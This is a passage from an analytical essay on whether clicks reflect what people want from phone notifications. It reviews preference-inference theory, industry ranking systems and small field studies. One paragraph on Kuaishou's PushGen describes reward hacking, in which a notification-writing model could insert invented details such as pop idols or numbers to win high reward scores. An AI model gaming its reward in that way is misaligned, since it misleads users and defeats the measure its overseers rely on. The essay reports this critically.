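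An operator can also sometimes move a low-ranked item to the top at random and see how the user responds. This is fairly safe for a news alert, but hiding a fraud alert at random would be reckless. Even if the operator solved the exposure problem completely, they would learn only what Ana would click if she saw everything. Her medicine reminder could appear at the top of the screen every morning for a year and still have a click rate of 5%.

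### The user with two selves

Milli and colleagues' model allows for people clicking things they don't value, but it doesn't explain why they do. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model one reason: people are often in conflict with themselves. They compare a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping that someone would take them away. They assume that the platform is run to make its users happy, not to make a profit, but that it has data only on their engagement.

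The user in the model looks at one item after another, such as videos in a feed, and has an impulsive self and a reflective self. Four quantities describe the situation:

- *p* is the chance that an item makes the impulsive self want another. When this happens, the user carries on automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the content's "moreishness".
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still has something to gain from continuing.
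- *v* is the average worth of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- *W* is what the user could have gained by spending the time on something else.

A visit therefore has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is still interested, which lasts for an average of 1/(1 − *q*) items, and each item brings a net gain of *v* − *W*. Then the reflective self has had enough, but the impulsive self may keep going for an average of *p*/(1 − *p*) further items. Each of those costs *W*, because the user gains nothing and could have been doing something else. Adding the phases gives:

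Expected engagement = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Expected benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The impulsive part has a plus sign in the formula for engagement and a minus sign in the formula for benefit. Suppose Ana's video app offers videos with *v* = 3 and *W* = 1. These invented cases show what can happen when its operator changes the content:

| Content | *q* | *p* | Videos per visit | Ana's net benefit |
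|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Holds her considered interest for longer | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| Harder still to stop watching | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |

The middle two rows both show five videos per visit, but Ana benefits ten times as much in one as in the other. An operator that looks only at the length of her visits can't distinguish the two cases. If the operator keeps making the videos harder to stop watching, engagement rises until *p* reaches 0.8. Beyond that, Ana's reflective self expects to lose by visiting, so she stops using the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, engagement is always highest at the level that leaves the user with no net benefit. A platform's engagement could therefore rise steadily until its users suddenly quit.

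The quality that makes content moreish might also make it more enjoyable on reflection, so moreish content isn't always bad for people. Suppose that, from the same starting point, *v* rises by two units for every unit of *p*. Ana's benefit then rises from 4 to 5 as *p* goes from 0 to 0.5, and falls after that, reaching zero at about 0.88. Engagement is a good guide to her benefit until *p* reaches 0.5, and a bad one after that.

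Kleinberg and colleagues show that the most engaging content can differ from the most beneficial content in only two ways. It can be more moreish, or it can hold the user's interest for longer while offering less value per item. Their example of the second is a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough. Similarly, a notification that reads "There is an update on your order" makes Ana open the app to learn that her parcel has arrived, so she clicks more without getting anything extra.

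They also prove that maximising engagement works nearly as well as maximising benefit if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. The second condition might hold within a narrow category, such as parcel updates, but it clearly fails for a list that mixes fraud alerts with suggested videos.

The model describes feeds, where the user's main defence is that their reflective self can refuse to visit an app that would waste their time. Notifications may weaken that defence. Kleinberg and colleagues note that when a platform's content is embedded elsewhere, the user can end up consuming it without having decided to visit the platform. A video suggestion on a locked screen seems to work in much the same way. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that behavioural signals disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions,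 especially when users have many items to deal with. If that is right, many people's responses to the dozens of notifications they receive each day are a poor guide to what they want on reflection.

A platform can learn more from other evidence. If Ana says in a survey that she meant to watch two videos and the log shows five, the three extra videos imply a moreishness of 0.75. The platform could also insert a suggested break and see how many people leave, or check whether fewer people choose to visit when visits are longer. As Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge, the platform can draw conclusions from design changes only if it already has some idea of how each change affects people, which the data alone can't supply.

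Their paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show how moreish any real notification is. It also assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual ones, which excludes the possibility that half an hour of comedy really is the best part of Ana's day.

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) extends the two-selves model to a user who knows that the algorithm is learning from her and tries to steer it. For example, someone opens a music service at work, wanting calm music, but her impulsive self listens for longer to something else, which earns the platform more. Suppose she listens to an average of ten songs when she accepts the distracting music and four when she accepts the calm music. If she always accepts the calm music, offering it is better for the platform only if she accepts the distracting music less than 40% of the time. Steering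 is harder when other users with different interests shape the algorithm's default. On this model, Ana could train her phone to stop suggesting videos, but she would have to keep refusing some that she is tempted to open. Her clicks would also become harder to interpret, since some of her refusals would be tactical.

### Opposite wants, identical behaviour

Kleinberg and colleagues know in advance what kind of mistake their user makes, but an operator watching a real person has to work out both what she wants and what kind of mistake she makes.

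Even when a user makes no systematic mistakes, her choices may not reveal what the operator needs to know. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers methods from economics and computer science for trying to infer people's motives from their behaviour. In a standard model in which people choose better options more often, the frequencies of two choices reveal only the difference in worth between them. Ana opens 5% of her medicine reminders, so in the model, opening one is worth about 2.9 units less than leaving it unopened (the natural logarithm of 95/5). That ranking is correct, because she has already read the reminder on the locked screen. But the operator needs to know whether she is better off receiving the reminder, and her behaviour doesn't show this because she never chose between receiving it and not receiving it.

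The problem is much worse when the user may be irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a person's behaviour does not uniquely determine what they want and how they plan. They model a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function scores everything the person could do in each situation by how much they want it. The planner turns those scores into actions, and contains all the person's reasoning, habits and errors. They make the observer's task as easy as possible by assuming that the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

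Even then, any reward function at all fits the behaviour, because there is always a planner that would produce the same actions from it. The proof takes one line. Choose any reward function, and pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and always does what the person in fact does. Armstrong and Mindermann pick out three such explanations that are especially simple. Applied to Ana, who swipes her medicine reminders away, they are:

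- She wants nothing, and swipes because that is what she always does.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, and does it perfectly.
- She wants the exact opposite of what she does, and gets it wrong every time.

A sensible person would say instead that Ana wants to stay well and finds reading the reminder is enough. All four explanations predict every swipe she will ever make. Watching her for longer can't distinguish them, because the observer in the proof already knows everything that watching could reveal. The second explanation is close to revealed preference, which gives a definite answer because it assumes people don't make mistakes.

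When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. All three odd explanations are very short by this measure, because a program can build them from a description of the person's behaviour with only a few extra instructions. Every explanation also has an opposite of about the same length, which reverses both the wants and the planner. Simplicity therefore gives no reason to prefer "Ana wants to be healthy and is fairly sensible" to "Ana wants to be ill and is very bad at it".

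They also argue that the sensible explanation is more complex than the odd ones because it would have to specify the size of every human bias, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This claim is a conjecture with weaker support. An explanation can be very detailed and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, just as the laws of physics might be the shortest description of a very complicated world. The argument from opposites doesn't depend on this conjecture, and it is a serious problem on its own because a system that chose the wrong explanation would work against its user.

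An operator can still predict Ana's clicks, because all the explanations lead to the same predictions. To claim that it has found what she wants, it needs assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and the operator can't get them from observation alone. People rely on such assumptions whenever they interpret each other, and they often agree in their judgements, which suggests that they share many of them.

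### How much a modest assumption can do

Armstrong and Mindermann say their result is no reason for despair, because there are many possible assumptions between perfect rationality and none at all. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues explored some of them in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). They began by assuming that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. This isn't enough by itself, because someone who always fails to get what they want is also consistent. They then tried adding one of two assumptions. The first was that people are fairly good at getting what they want, which makes it implausible that a person always defeats their own aims. The second was that the observer already knows what the person wants in some situations, and can use those to learn how the person acts on what they want.

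The second approach could work on a phone. If Ana has booked a flight, it is safe to assume she wants to know about a gate change. Suppose she reads gate changes on the locked screen and swipes them away. The software could learn that Ana swipes away even notifications she wants, and interpret her swipes on medicine reminders accordingly. This assumes she treats both kinds of notification the same way, but Shah and colleagues warn that people may well have different biases in different tasks.

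In their experiments, simulated agents with human-like biases, such as overconfidence, short-sightedness and giving in to temptation, moved around a grid towards rewards. The researchers then trained a neural network to infer how the agents planned and which rewards they were pursuing. Learning the bias could be better than assuming the wrong one. But the network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and this outweighed the gain from learning the bias, even when the researchers supplied some of the rewards. The results show that the assumptions don't make the problem easy, but they come from simulated agents in 2019, so they don't show how well a current system would do with real people.

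Mistakes can even help an observer infer what someone wants, if the observer knows what kind of mistakes they are. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person who could head for one of two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so their behaviour doesn't reveal their preference. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and goes for their favourite, so an observer who knows about the optimism learns more about their preference than from the rational person's behaviour.

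An operator can also use evidence other than behaviour. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a very strong hand. She calls his bet, either because she wants his money and has worked out the odds, or because she wants him to win and his confident manner makes her think he will. Her call is consistent with either motive, but anyone who could see the steps of her reasoning would know which she had. Nobody can see Ana's reasoning, so the closest substitute is to ask her. Amartya Sen argued long ago that finding out what people prefer takes introspection and discussion as well as observed choices, and *Recommended Selves* (2026) applies this point to recommender systems. If Ana says she wants her medicine reminder, and the operator assumes that she knows what she wants and is telling the truth, it can set aside the explanation that she wants to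 be ill. That assumption is also normative, but most people would accept it more readily than the assumption that she wants whatever she clicks.

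## What operators say their systems optimise

An operator that claims to show people what they want must assume something about how clicks relate to wants. The best public evidence of those assumptions is in operators' own help pages, engineering posts and research papers. The papers are often franker about a system's aim, because companies write them to convince other engineers that a method works, whereas they write help pages to reassure users.

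### What Facebook's "want" could mean

Meta lists the outcomes that its models predict before Facebook sends a notification. Most are actions that Facebook can log, such as whether the user will click the notification, open the app, react to the related post or turn off push notifications. But one is about what the user wants: "How likely is it that you want to receive this notification?" If Facebook could predict that, its ranking would serve users much better than one based only on predicted clicks.

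Meta names four signals that influence this prediction:

- how many notifications of the same type the user has clicked
- whether they use Facebook on the web, Android or an iPhone
- how long ago they were last active on Facebook
- how long ago they last looked at their notifications

All four also appear in one of Meta's lists of signals for predicting clicks. The only other signal on that list is whether the user is on Facebook at the time.

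All four signals are the same for two notifications of the same type that arrive together. If Facebook has two birthday reminders for Ana, one for her sister and one for a man she met once at a conference, a model with only these signals would give both the same chance of being wanted. Meta's wording allows for other signals. For another of its click predictions, Meta lists how often the user has clicked notifications from the same person, group or Page, so on the published lists that prediction depends more on who the notification is about than the "want" prediction does.

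These are all input signals. What the prediction means depends on the training label, and Meta doesn't say what that is. The label could be the user's answer to a survey question about whether they wanted a notification, in which case the model would predict a stated preference and use past clicks only as evidence of it. It could also be a click, which would make the "want" prediction a second click prediction. Or it could be whether the user leaves notifications on for another week, which measures tolerance. If Ana is glad of her sister's birthday reminder but swipes it away after reading it, the survey and leave-on labels would probably count it as wanted, and the click label would not.

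Meta doesn't publish how it weighs the predictions against each other either. Suppose a video suggestion has a 40% chance of a click and a 1% chance that Ana responds by turning off push notifications. If the engineers count a turn-off as 10 lost clicks, the suggestion scores 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30, and Facebook sends it. If they count it as 100, the score is 0.40 − 1.00 = −0.60, and Facebook holds it back. Both weightings fit Meta's description. Even the larger penalty needn't reflect concern for Ana, because a company loses a way to reach users who turn off its push notifications.

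Ana can switch types of notification on or off, choose which ones Facebook pushes to her phone, and unfollow people, Pages and groups. Meta describes no way for her to see or correct the estimate of what she wants.

### Rewards and penalties at X and Instagram

X's *Notifications Recommendations* explains how the company picks posts to recommend by notification. The software gathers about 1,400 candidate posts for a user, and a simple model cuts them to 50. A larger model then ranks those by how likely the user is to open the notification and to like, repost, reply to or quote the post. X also lists the feedback it collects for training and analysis, including opens, dismissals, likes, abuse reports, whether the user disables notifications, and how long they stay active on X afterwards. X comes closer to naming its training labels than Meta's page on Facebook does, but doesn't specify which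 behaviours train which model or how much each one counts.

For new and infrequent users, X adds a model of post quality that is the same for everyone. It rewards posts that lead to "positive user experiences, such as repost, reply, quote and user active minutes", and heavily penalises posts likely to attract dislikes or abuse reports. The model therefore counts time spent in the app as good by definition. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the user has two selves, and the reflective self would rather have spent some of those minutes elsewhere. X tells users they can't change the parameters of its quality model.

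X does use one kind of stated preference. Pressing "See less often", the button Milli and colleagues chose as their anchor, affects a user's later notifications. For regular users, X gives such choices and recent engagement more weight than the user's interests. X counts past behaviour over periods ranging from the last 30 minutes to the last 90 days, so a standard Ana has held for twenty years can affect those counts only through what she has done on X in the last 90 days.

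Meta is more explicit about Instagram. In a 2025 engineering post, it says it trains Instagram's notification models to increase click-through rate (the share of notifications that people click) and other measures such as time spent. It acknowledges that, as a side effect, the models favour whatever a person engaged with before, so someone who often looks at one friend's posts may be notified only about that friend. People may find this spammy and turn notifications off.

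Meta's remedy is to multiply the engagement score by a penalty for repetition:

Final score = *R* × *D*

*R* is the score from the engagement models. *D* starts at 1, and the software multiplies it by 1 − *w* for each way in which a candidate closely resembles a recent notification, such as having the same author or coming from the same part of the app. Here *w* is a weight between 0 and 1 that engineers can adjust.

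In a hypothetical example, Instagram has just notified Ana about a story (a short-lived post) from her friend Marta. The weights are 0.3 for a repeated author and 0.2 for a second story in a row.

| Candidate | *R* | Same author? | Another story? | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New story from Marta | 0.60 | × 0.7 | × 0.8 | 0.336 |
| Story from another friend | 0.45 | No penalty | × 0.8 | 0.360 |
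| Cooking video | 0.40 | No penalty | No penalty | 0.400 |

The penalties reverse the order, and on most days Ana may well prefer the more varied mix. But the penalties depend only on how similar a notification is to earlier ones. If Marta were posting news of her newborn baby from the hospital, Ana might want every update, but the software would apply the same penalties.

Meta reports that the new system sends significantly fewer notifications and has a higher click-through rate, but gives no figures. A higher rate is weak evidence of improvement when the number of notifications falls. If an operator sends 100 notifications and gets 10 clicks, the rate is 10%. If it then holds back the 30 least promising, which would have brought one click in total, the rate rises to about 13% even though clicks fall to nine. Fewer interruptions may benefit users, but the click-through rate can't show whether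 the operator held back the notifications they would have chosen to give up.

### When a language model writes the notification

Meta hopes eventually to use large language models to rephrase Instagram's notifications. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, already uses language models to write its notifications. *PushGen* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one model puts a video's content into words and a second writes several possible notifications in set styles, such as suspenseful, emotional or practical. A third, the reward model, picks the one to send.

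To train the reward model, the researchers sent different texts about the same video to small groups of users and recorded which text had the higher click-through rate. Using the same video meant its popularity couldn't explain the difference. The reward model picked the winning text about 74% of the time. In a live test, the new texts had a click-through rate 14% higher than the machine-written texts they replaced, and the number of daily users rose by 0.067%.

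Bie and colleagues describe the winning texts as better aligned with user preference, but the label records only which wording drew more clicks. A suspenseful text can draw more clicks by leaving out what happens in the video. After the researchers trained the writing model on Kuaishou's past notifications, suspenseful texts rose from 6% to 11.8% of the reward model's choices. Practical texts rose from 1.8% to 9%, so withholding information was clearly not the only way for a text to be chosen.

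The researchers also found that mentioning a pop idol or a specific number often attracts clicks. They considered training the writing model to produce whatever the reward model scored highly, but warn that it could then learn to insert such details even when they don't match the video. Engineers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the job the score was meant to measure. Bie and colleagues considered invented content unacceptable, so for now they use the reward model only to choose between finished texts. They brought this standard of accuracy to the system themselves, since optimising for clicks would have favoured the invented details.

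A later Kuaishou system selects the videos. Lin, Li and colleagues trained it on click histories, though they acknowledge in *PushDualGen* (2026) that clicks only partly reflect users' preferences. They tested it for 14 days on about 150 million users, half of whom stayed on the old system. Clicks rose by only 0.43%, but the "effective play rate", one of their measures of satisfaction after the click, rose from 64.5% to 69.9%, and the dislike rate fell from 0.053% to 0.033%. An operator that looked only at clicks would have missed most of the change. The other measures are still behavioural proxies, but they can reveal when a notification drew someone to a video they didn't want to watch.

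After the system picks a video, it can also write a short text, which Lin and colleagues present as an explanation of the recommendation. However, they train it to reproduce the notification text that accompanied a video the user clicked. The text is therefore closer to an advertisement for the video than to an account of why the system chose it. Ana couldn't use it to learn what the system had concluded about her, so it wouldn't help her correct a mistake.

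Kuaishou's papers state the business purpose openly. Bie and colleagues write that push notifications are crucial for maintaining the number of daily users and bringing people back. That purpose can shape a system even if no model has it as a training label. If engineers try ten versions and release the one that adds the most daily users, they have optimised for daily users, whatever each version learned to predict. Outsiders can't check for this because companies rarely publish their rules for choosing which version to release or their tests of rejected versions.

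Agrawal (2026), in *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition*, argues that operators should use language models for what he calls persuasive messaging. In place of "Order your favorite pizza now", a model that knew the weather and the user's habits could mention the rainy evening and add that their usual restaurant was still open. Agrawal rejects click-through rate as a definition of quality because a manipulative message can score well on it. He proposes six qualities instead:

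- relevance to the user's situation
- clarity
- an obvious next step
- an appealing way of introducing new things
- variety of wording
- persuasion without deception or manipulation

He would forbid false claims of scarcity and keep fixed templates for messages such as fraud warnings, which don't need to persuade anyone.

These rules would prevent some abuses, but a message could have all six qualities and still encourage the user to do something they wouldn't want to do on reflection. Ana might have decided to eat at home this month to save money, and an honest, clear and well-timed message about pizza could still change her mind.

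The evidence for the proposal is also weaker than it looks. Agrawal rejects click-through rate as a definition of quality, but relies largely on clicks and purchases to show that language models improve quality. He also credits PushGen with 3.2 times more varied vocabulary and an 18% advantage in engagement after four weeks, but Bie and colleagues report neither figure. His survey includes a more useful result from the delivery company DoorDash, which kept the recommended item the same and changed only the wording. Engagement rose by 1.8%, which suggests that wording alone has a modest effect.

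### Importance as phone makers judge it

Apple, Google and Samsung instead describe software that examines what a notification says and judges how important it is. When Apple introduced priority notifications in a test version of iOS 18.4, it told users in settings that the phone analyses "the content of notifications for importance", according to iClarified's *New 'Prioritize Notifications' Feature Added in iOS 18.4 Beta* (2025). The feature was off by default in that version, and according to 9to5Mac it puts the most important alerts first, however old they are. Apple's Reduce Interruptions mode silences everything that doesn't seem to need immediate attention. Apple's example of a message that should get through is a text about an early pickup from daycare.

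Software like this would probably rank Ana's notifications better than a ranking based on her clicks would. Almost anyone can tell from the text that a fraud alert matters more than a suggested video. The software could also recognise that a recall notice for her tablets matters, even if it came from an app she had never opened.

The software seems to judge importance by a standard that most people would share. None of the three companies explains how it trained its software to apply that standard. They might have used paid raters' judgements, a language model's general judgement, users' reactions, or a mixture of these. As long as Ana agrees with most people, the software can often be right about what matters to her without having learned anything about her. But it may misjudge the messages from her parents' committee, which look trivial to everyone else although she has promised to read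 them, and a reminder about hay fever tablets, which may look more urgent than it is.

Google's standard is easier to see, because its Notification organizer silences notifications by named category. It began to reach Pixel phones on 2 December 2025, according to Android Central's *How to set up and use Android AI notification organizer*. When Android Authority tried it with three kinds of notification from a single test app, it silenced the promotion and the suggestion but not the conversation. It could therefore silence a bank's credit card offer and let through the same bank's fraud alert, which a ranking by app can't do.

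The default categories are promotions and news, and Google lets users add social and suggested content. These categories are the same for everyone, so someone who follows a local election closely would find her news alerts silenced until she changed the setting. Droid Life's *Google Adds Notification Organizer to Pixel Phones* quotes a warning in the settings that the feature "may sometimes make mistakes", and Android Central suggests excluding apps that send critical notifications, such as banking apps. That would protect Ana's fraud alert, but it would also let the credit card offer through.

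On 26 November 2026, Mehta and AssembleDebug found unfinished code for a feature that would put urgent notifications in a top slot. The feature would extend Google's role because the phone would decide what is important or time-sensitive. In Priority Conversations, which Pixel phones already have, the user marks the people whose messages should come first.

Samsung's version arrived with the Galaxy S26 and its One UI 8.5 software, according to Android Authority's *Galaxy S26 series unlocks One UI 8.5's smartest notification feature yet*. By June 2026 it had also reached the S25 and several folding phones, PhoneArena's *Samsung might not be done with the Galaxy S25 yet* reported. Samsung (2026) says the system judges importance from "user information and notification content". It doesn't define user information, which might mean Ana's contacts, calendar or past clicks, so readers can't tell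 how far the judgement is specific to her.

Samsung's *Troubleshoot Notification highlights on your Galaxy phone* attributes some errors to "keyword-based criteria", which Samsung plans to improve. If a word such as "urgent" raises a notification's priority, advertisers could use it too. Samsung also moves a priority notification back among the ordinary ones once the user has viewed it twice. This keeps the top of the list from filling up, but if Ana glances at her medicine reminder twice while cooking, it loses its priority before she has taken the tablet. The feature works only in the phone's main language, so if her phone is set to English, it can't prioritise a message her sister writes in Spanish.

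The companies give users similar switches but differ in how far a user's own choice can override the software:

| | Turn it off for one app | Make sure someone or something gets through | Tell it what is important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Yes | Yes, by allowing a person or app in Reduce Interruptions | No such setting described |
| Google (organizer) | Yes | By excluding the whole app | Only by choosing categories to silence |
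| Samsung | Yes | No such setting described | No such setting described |

Apple's rule is the clearest. If Ana has specifically allowed or silenced a person or app in one of these modes, her choice always overrides the software's judgement. Apple's idea of importance applies only where she hasn't made a choice.

### Briefings built around goals

Google makes a stronger claim for Daily Brief, a morning digest in its Gemini assistant. Choosing what to show someone in a digest is much the same problem as prioritising notifications, although Daily Brief doesn't decide which notifications make a sound. In *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026), Google promises that the digest prioritises items "based on your specific goals". Google launched it in May for paying subscribers in the United States and was making it free there by September, according to 9to5Google's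 *Gemini app makes Daily Brief free in the US* (2026).

The software draws on the user's email, calendar and past conversations with Gemini. According to Google's help page, one section of the brief lists timely tasks and another suggests steps towards longer-term goals. The user can see where an item came from, rate it as helpful or unhelpful, discuss it with Gemini, and either mark it complete or dismiss it. The choice between completing and dismissing would help with Ana's medicine reminder, because marking it complete would record that she had taken the medicine, which a swipe does not.

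It is less clear how the software knows her goals. Google describes no list of them that she could read, edit or put in order. If she marks a training run suggested in the brief as unhelpful, she may have given up on the marathon, or she may have a sore knee or a better plan. She could explain in a chat, but only after the software had made a suggestion based on its guess. Google is also inconsistent about consent. The announcement describes the feature as opt-in, while the help page describes it as automatic for eligible users who have connected their Google apps and switched on Gemini's memory. Someone who did both for another reason might find a list of inferred goals that she never asked for.

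Google may be planning to let people state their priorities directly. In July, Android Authority's *Gemini Daily Brief could soon become much more useful and customizable* (2026) found an inactive text box for describing what the brief should include or leave out. In August, Android Authority's *Google is working on a new UI for customizing Gemini Daily Brief* (2026) found that a button had replaced it, with options to prioritise a topic or type a request. Google had not switched on or confirmed either feature. With such a box, Ana could write that health comes first but hay fever can wait, and a language model might apply that to a recall notice that none of her rules covered. She would still need a way to check that the system followed her instruction when her past behaviour suggested different priorities.

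## Field studies that compare what people did with what they said mattered

Researchers can partly test whether clicks track what people want by logging what people do with their notifications, asking them how much each one mattered, and comparing the two records. Only a few teams have done this, with small groups of volunteers, and most teams collected their data before phones began to estimate importance from a notification's text.

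### Forty users and their ratings

Visuri, van Berkel and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Smartphone Notifications' User Interactions and Content Importance*, made the most direct comparison. Between January and March 2017, 40 people installed an Android app called Notification Diary and used it for an average of 12 days. The app logged each notification and how it left the list. It later showed users the notifications they had clicked or swiped away, and they rated the importance of the content and how good the timing was on scales that went up to 5. They could skip anything.

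The log contains 113,197 notifications, but people faced far fewer alerts than that. When a chat app bundles its messages, it reposts the whole bundle each time a new message arrives, so four messages can leave 13 entries. The researchers labelled the surplus entries as replaced, and these made up 83% of the log. The phone removed another 5% automatically. Of the rest, users clicked 2,968 and dismissed 11,019. Users rated 4,520 notifications for importance.

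| | Clicked | Dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications in the log | 2,968 | 11,019 |
| Average importance rating | 3.91 | 3.22 |
| Share of rated ones with the top rating (5) | 49.2% | 44.2% |
| Share of rated ones with a low rating (1 or below) | 12.6% | 28.6% |
| Top-rated, if the shares held for all | about 1,460 | about 4,870 |
| Low-rated, if the shares held for all | about 370 | about 3,150 |

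Users gave the top rating almost as often to notifications they had swiped away as to ones they had clicked, so a click is very weak evidence that a notification mattered a great deal. A dismissal is some evidence that a notification didn't matter, because dismissed notifications were more than twice as likely as clicked ones to get a low rating.

The researchers measured the overall link between rating and action with Cramer's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, and got 0.216. Squaring that gives about 0.05, which here means the ratings account for about 5% of the variation in whether people clicked or dismissed a notification. The link is statistically significant, but the test treats every rating as independent, and many of them came from the same few people.

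The last two rows of the table apply the shares to every notification that users clicked or dismissed. If those shares hold, about 6,330 notifications deserved the top rating, and users clicked about 1,460 of them, or 23%. Users clicked 21% of all these notifications, so choosing the same number at random would have found 21% of the top-rated ones. An operator who hid everything that users would dismiss would remove about 89% of the low-rated notifications, but also about 4,870 top-rated ones.

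The 23% is only an illustration, because users didn't rate most of the notifications it covers. They rated about a third of the notifications they had acted on, and they chose which ones to rate. Five especially active users supplied more than a third of all the ratings, while another five supplied 3%. If users tended to skip dull notifications, the true shares of top ratings are lower than the table shows.

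The log also leaves out the clock, the Android system, Play Store downloads and Facebook Messenger. The software counted a click if the notification's app came onto the screen within 7.5 seconds of the notification disappearing, and the researchers made these exclusions because that method doesn't work for every app. Alarms are probably among the notifications that people most want and least often open, so including them might have widened the gap between clicks and importance. Including Messenger might have narrowed it, since people often open their messages.

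Visuri and colleagues also grouped the notifications by category of app and found that importance differed between categories, with users rating news highest on average and weather lowest. The order of the categories by importance didn't match how people interacted with them. The source of a notification is therefore a clue to its importance, but a phone that used clicks to rank these categories would have ranked them wrongly.

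This isn't an exact test of app rank, because the researchers pooled 40 people and compared categories. Ana's phone might do better if it ranked her apps by her own clicks. The researchers also didn't test a ranking by time spent in each app. But pooling can't explain why people gave so many individual notifications the top rating and still swiped them away.

Some of the mismatch comes from the number of recent notifications rather than their content. People were more likely than usual to act on a notification if nothing else had arrived recently, and the more notifications had come in the previous half hour, the less likely they were to act on the next (a correlation of −0.66). Ana might open a message from her bank on a quiet Sunday and leave a similar one untouched on a busy Monday. Software trained on her clicks could treat this as a loss of interest in her bank.

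### How actions can help to predict preferences

Another field study seems to support the opposite conclusion. Li and colleagues (2022) followed 35 users for a week and compared two ways of adapting a model that predicts how people want their notifications handled. Adapting it with users' actions improved it by 39%, while adapting it with labels that users supplied improved it by 42%. Using actions therefore achieved more than nine-tenths of the gain from using labels, and it required no effort from users.

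Both results can be true, because a model can learn from many weak clues about the same kind of notification without interpreting each click correctly. Suppose Ana receives 200 parcel updates and 200 game invitations over a year. She wants 80% of the parcel updates and 10% of the invitations. She clicks 20% of the notifications she wants and 5% of those she doesn't.

| | Received | Wanted | Clicked |
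|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel updates | 200 | 160 | 34 |
| Game invitations | 200 | 20 | 13 |

Ana clicks 36 of the 180 notifications she wants, or 20%, which is close to the figure from Visuri's data. If software treated every clicked notification as wanted and every unclicked one as unwanted, it would classify 61% of the 400 correctly. But the totals show that she clicks parcel updates more often than invitations. Software that used those totals to show every parcel update and hide every invitation would classify 85% correctly.

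This works because Ana's clicks relate to her wants in the same way for both types. Her medicine reminder broke that pattern in the hidden-variable model, where her clicks on it carried no information. An average improvement of 39% could easily include no improvement for notifications like that one. The percentages are also relative to the model's starting score. If that had been 0.50, actions would have raised it to about 0.70 and labels to 0.71, and either version would still make many mistakes.

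Li's comparison is encouraging for an operator that wants to predict preferences while asking users less. The operator would still need to ask some users, because without their answers nobody could have known how much the actions helped the predictions.

Visuri and colleagues also built a filter, which combined the words of a notification with the user's situation and was right 91% of the time on average. That figure is too high because they checked the filter against people's ratings for dismissed notifications but assumed that users wanted everything they had clicked, even though 12.6% of the rated clicks had a low rating. The filter wrongly hid about 4% of wanted notifications and let through 29% of unwanted ones. They also cited a rise in the click rate, from 1% to 7%, as a sign that filtering worked. By their own argument, clicks can't show whether it did, and they acknowledge that they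 couldn't check whether users thought a hidden notification should have been hidden.

### Rules that users turned down

Another way to compare behaviour with preference is to tell people what their behaviour implies and see whether they agree. *PrefMiner* (Mehrotra, Hendley and Musolesi, 2016) did this with an Android app that looked for patterns in the notifications a person dismissed and turned them into readable rules. One example was to stop Facebook notifications with the words "candy" and "crush" in the title. Another rule might stop a particular friend's WhatsApp messages at work. The user could accept a rule, reject it permanently or decide later, and the app hid nothing until the user accepted.

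The app grouped notifications by the words in their titles and calculated a rule's "confidence", the share of notifications in the group that the user had dismissed. If Ana had dismissed 18 of 20 game invitations at work, a rule against showing them there would have 90% confidence. In earlier tests on 11,185 notifications from 18 people, the researchers found that the type of notification and the user's location best predicted dismissals. With a minimum confidence of 80%, the rules identified about 35% of dismissed notifications, and people had dismissed more than 90% of the notifications the rules picked out.

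In a 15-day trial, the app proposed 179 rules to 16 people, who accepted 102 (57%). The other 77 rules also described things people regularly did, but those people didn't want the phone to act on them. Some people accepted four in five of their rules, and others only one in five. The real acceptance rate was probably lower, because the 57% excludes a participant who rejected every rule.

People may have refused a rule because it caught too much, because they feared missing something, or because the notification was no longer needed by the time they swiped it away. Mehrotra and colleagues knew about this last problem and called such items reminder notifications, giving alarms and calendar events as examples. To protect them, if a user had never clicked any notification from an app, PrefMiner treated everything from that app as a reminder and left it alone.

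The test would give the wrong result for Ana. She clicks 5% of her medicine reminders, so the app wouldn't be exempt. Since she dismisses the other 95%, a rule against them would pass even the strictest confidence threshold the researchers tried, and PrefMiner would propose to stop her medicine reminders. An app that sent her only junk would be exempt as long as she never clicked on its notifications. Mehrotra and colleagues concede that their method doesn't detect reminders accurately.

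PrefMiner applied a rule only if the user accepted it, so Ana could refuse. The accepted rules removed about 46% of the notifications people would otherwise have had to dismiss, or 12 a day. The researchers report 100% precision, but only in the sense that users had agreed to every rule. Someone who agrees to block messages containing "sale" may still want to see one from a cousin about the sale of their grandmother's house.

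Twelve of the 16 participants filled in a questionnaire at the end. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average rating was 4.33 for the statement that the app had filtered most of what they didn't want, and 1.58 for the statement that it had hidden things they did want. Those answers are encouraging, but four participants didn't respond, and the others could report a wrongly hidden notification only if they found out about it.

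### The same message in the middle of different tasks

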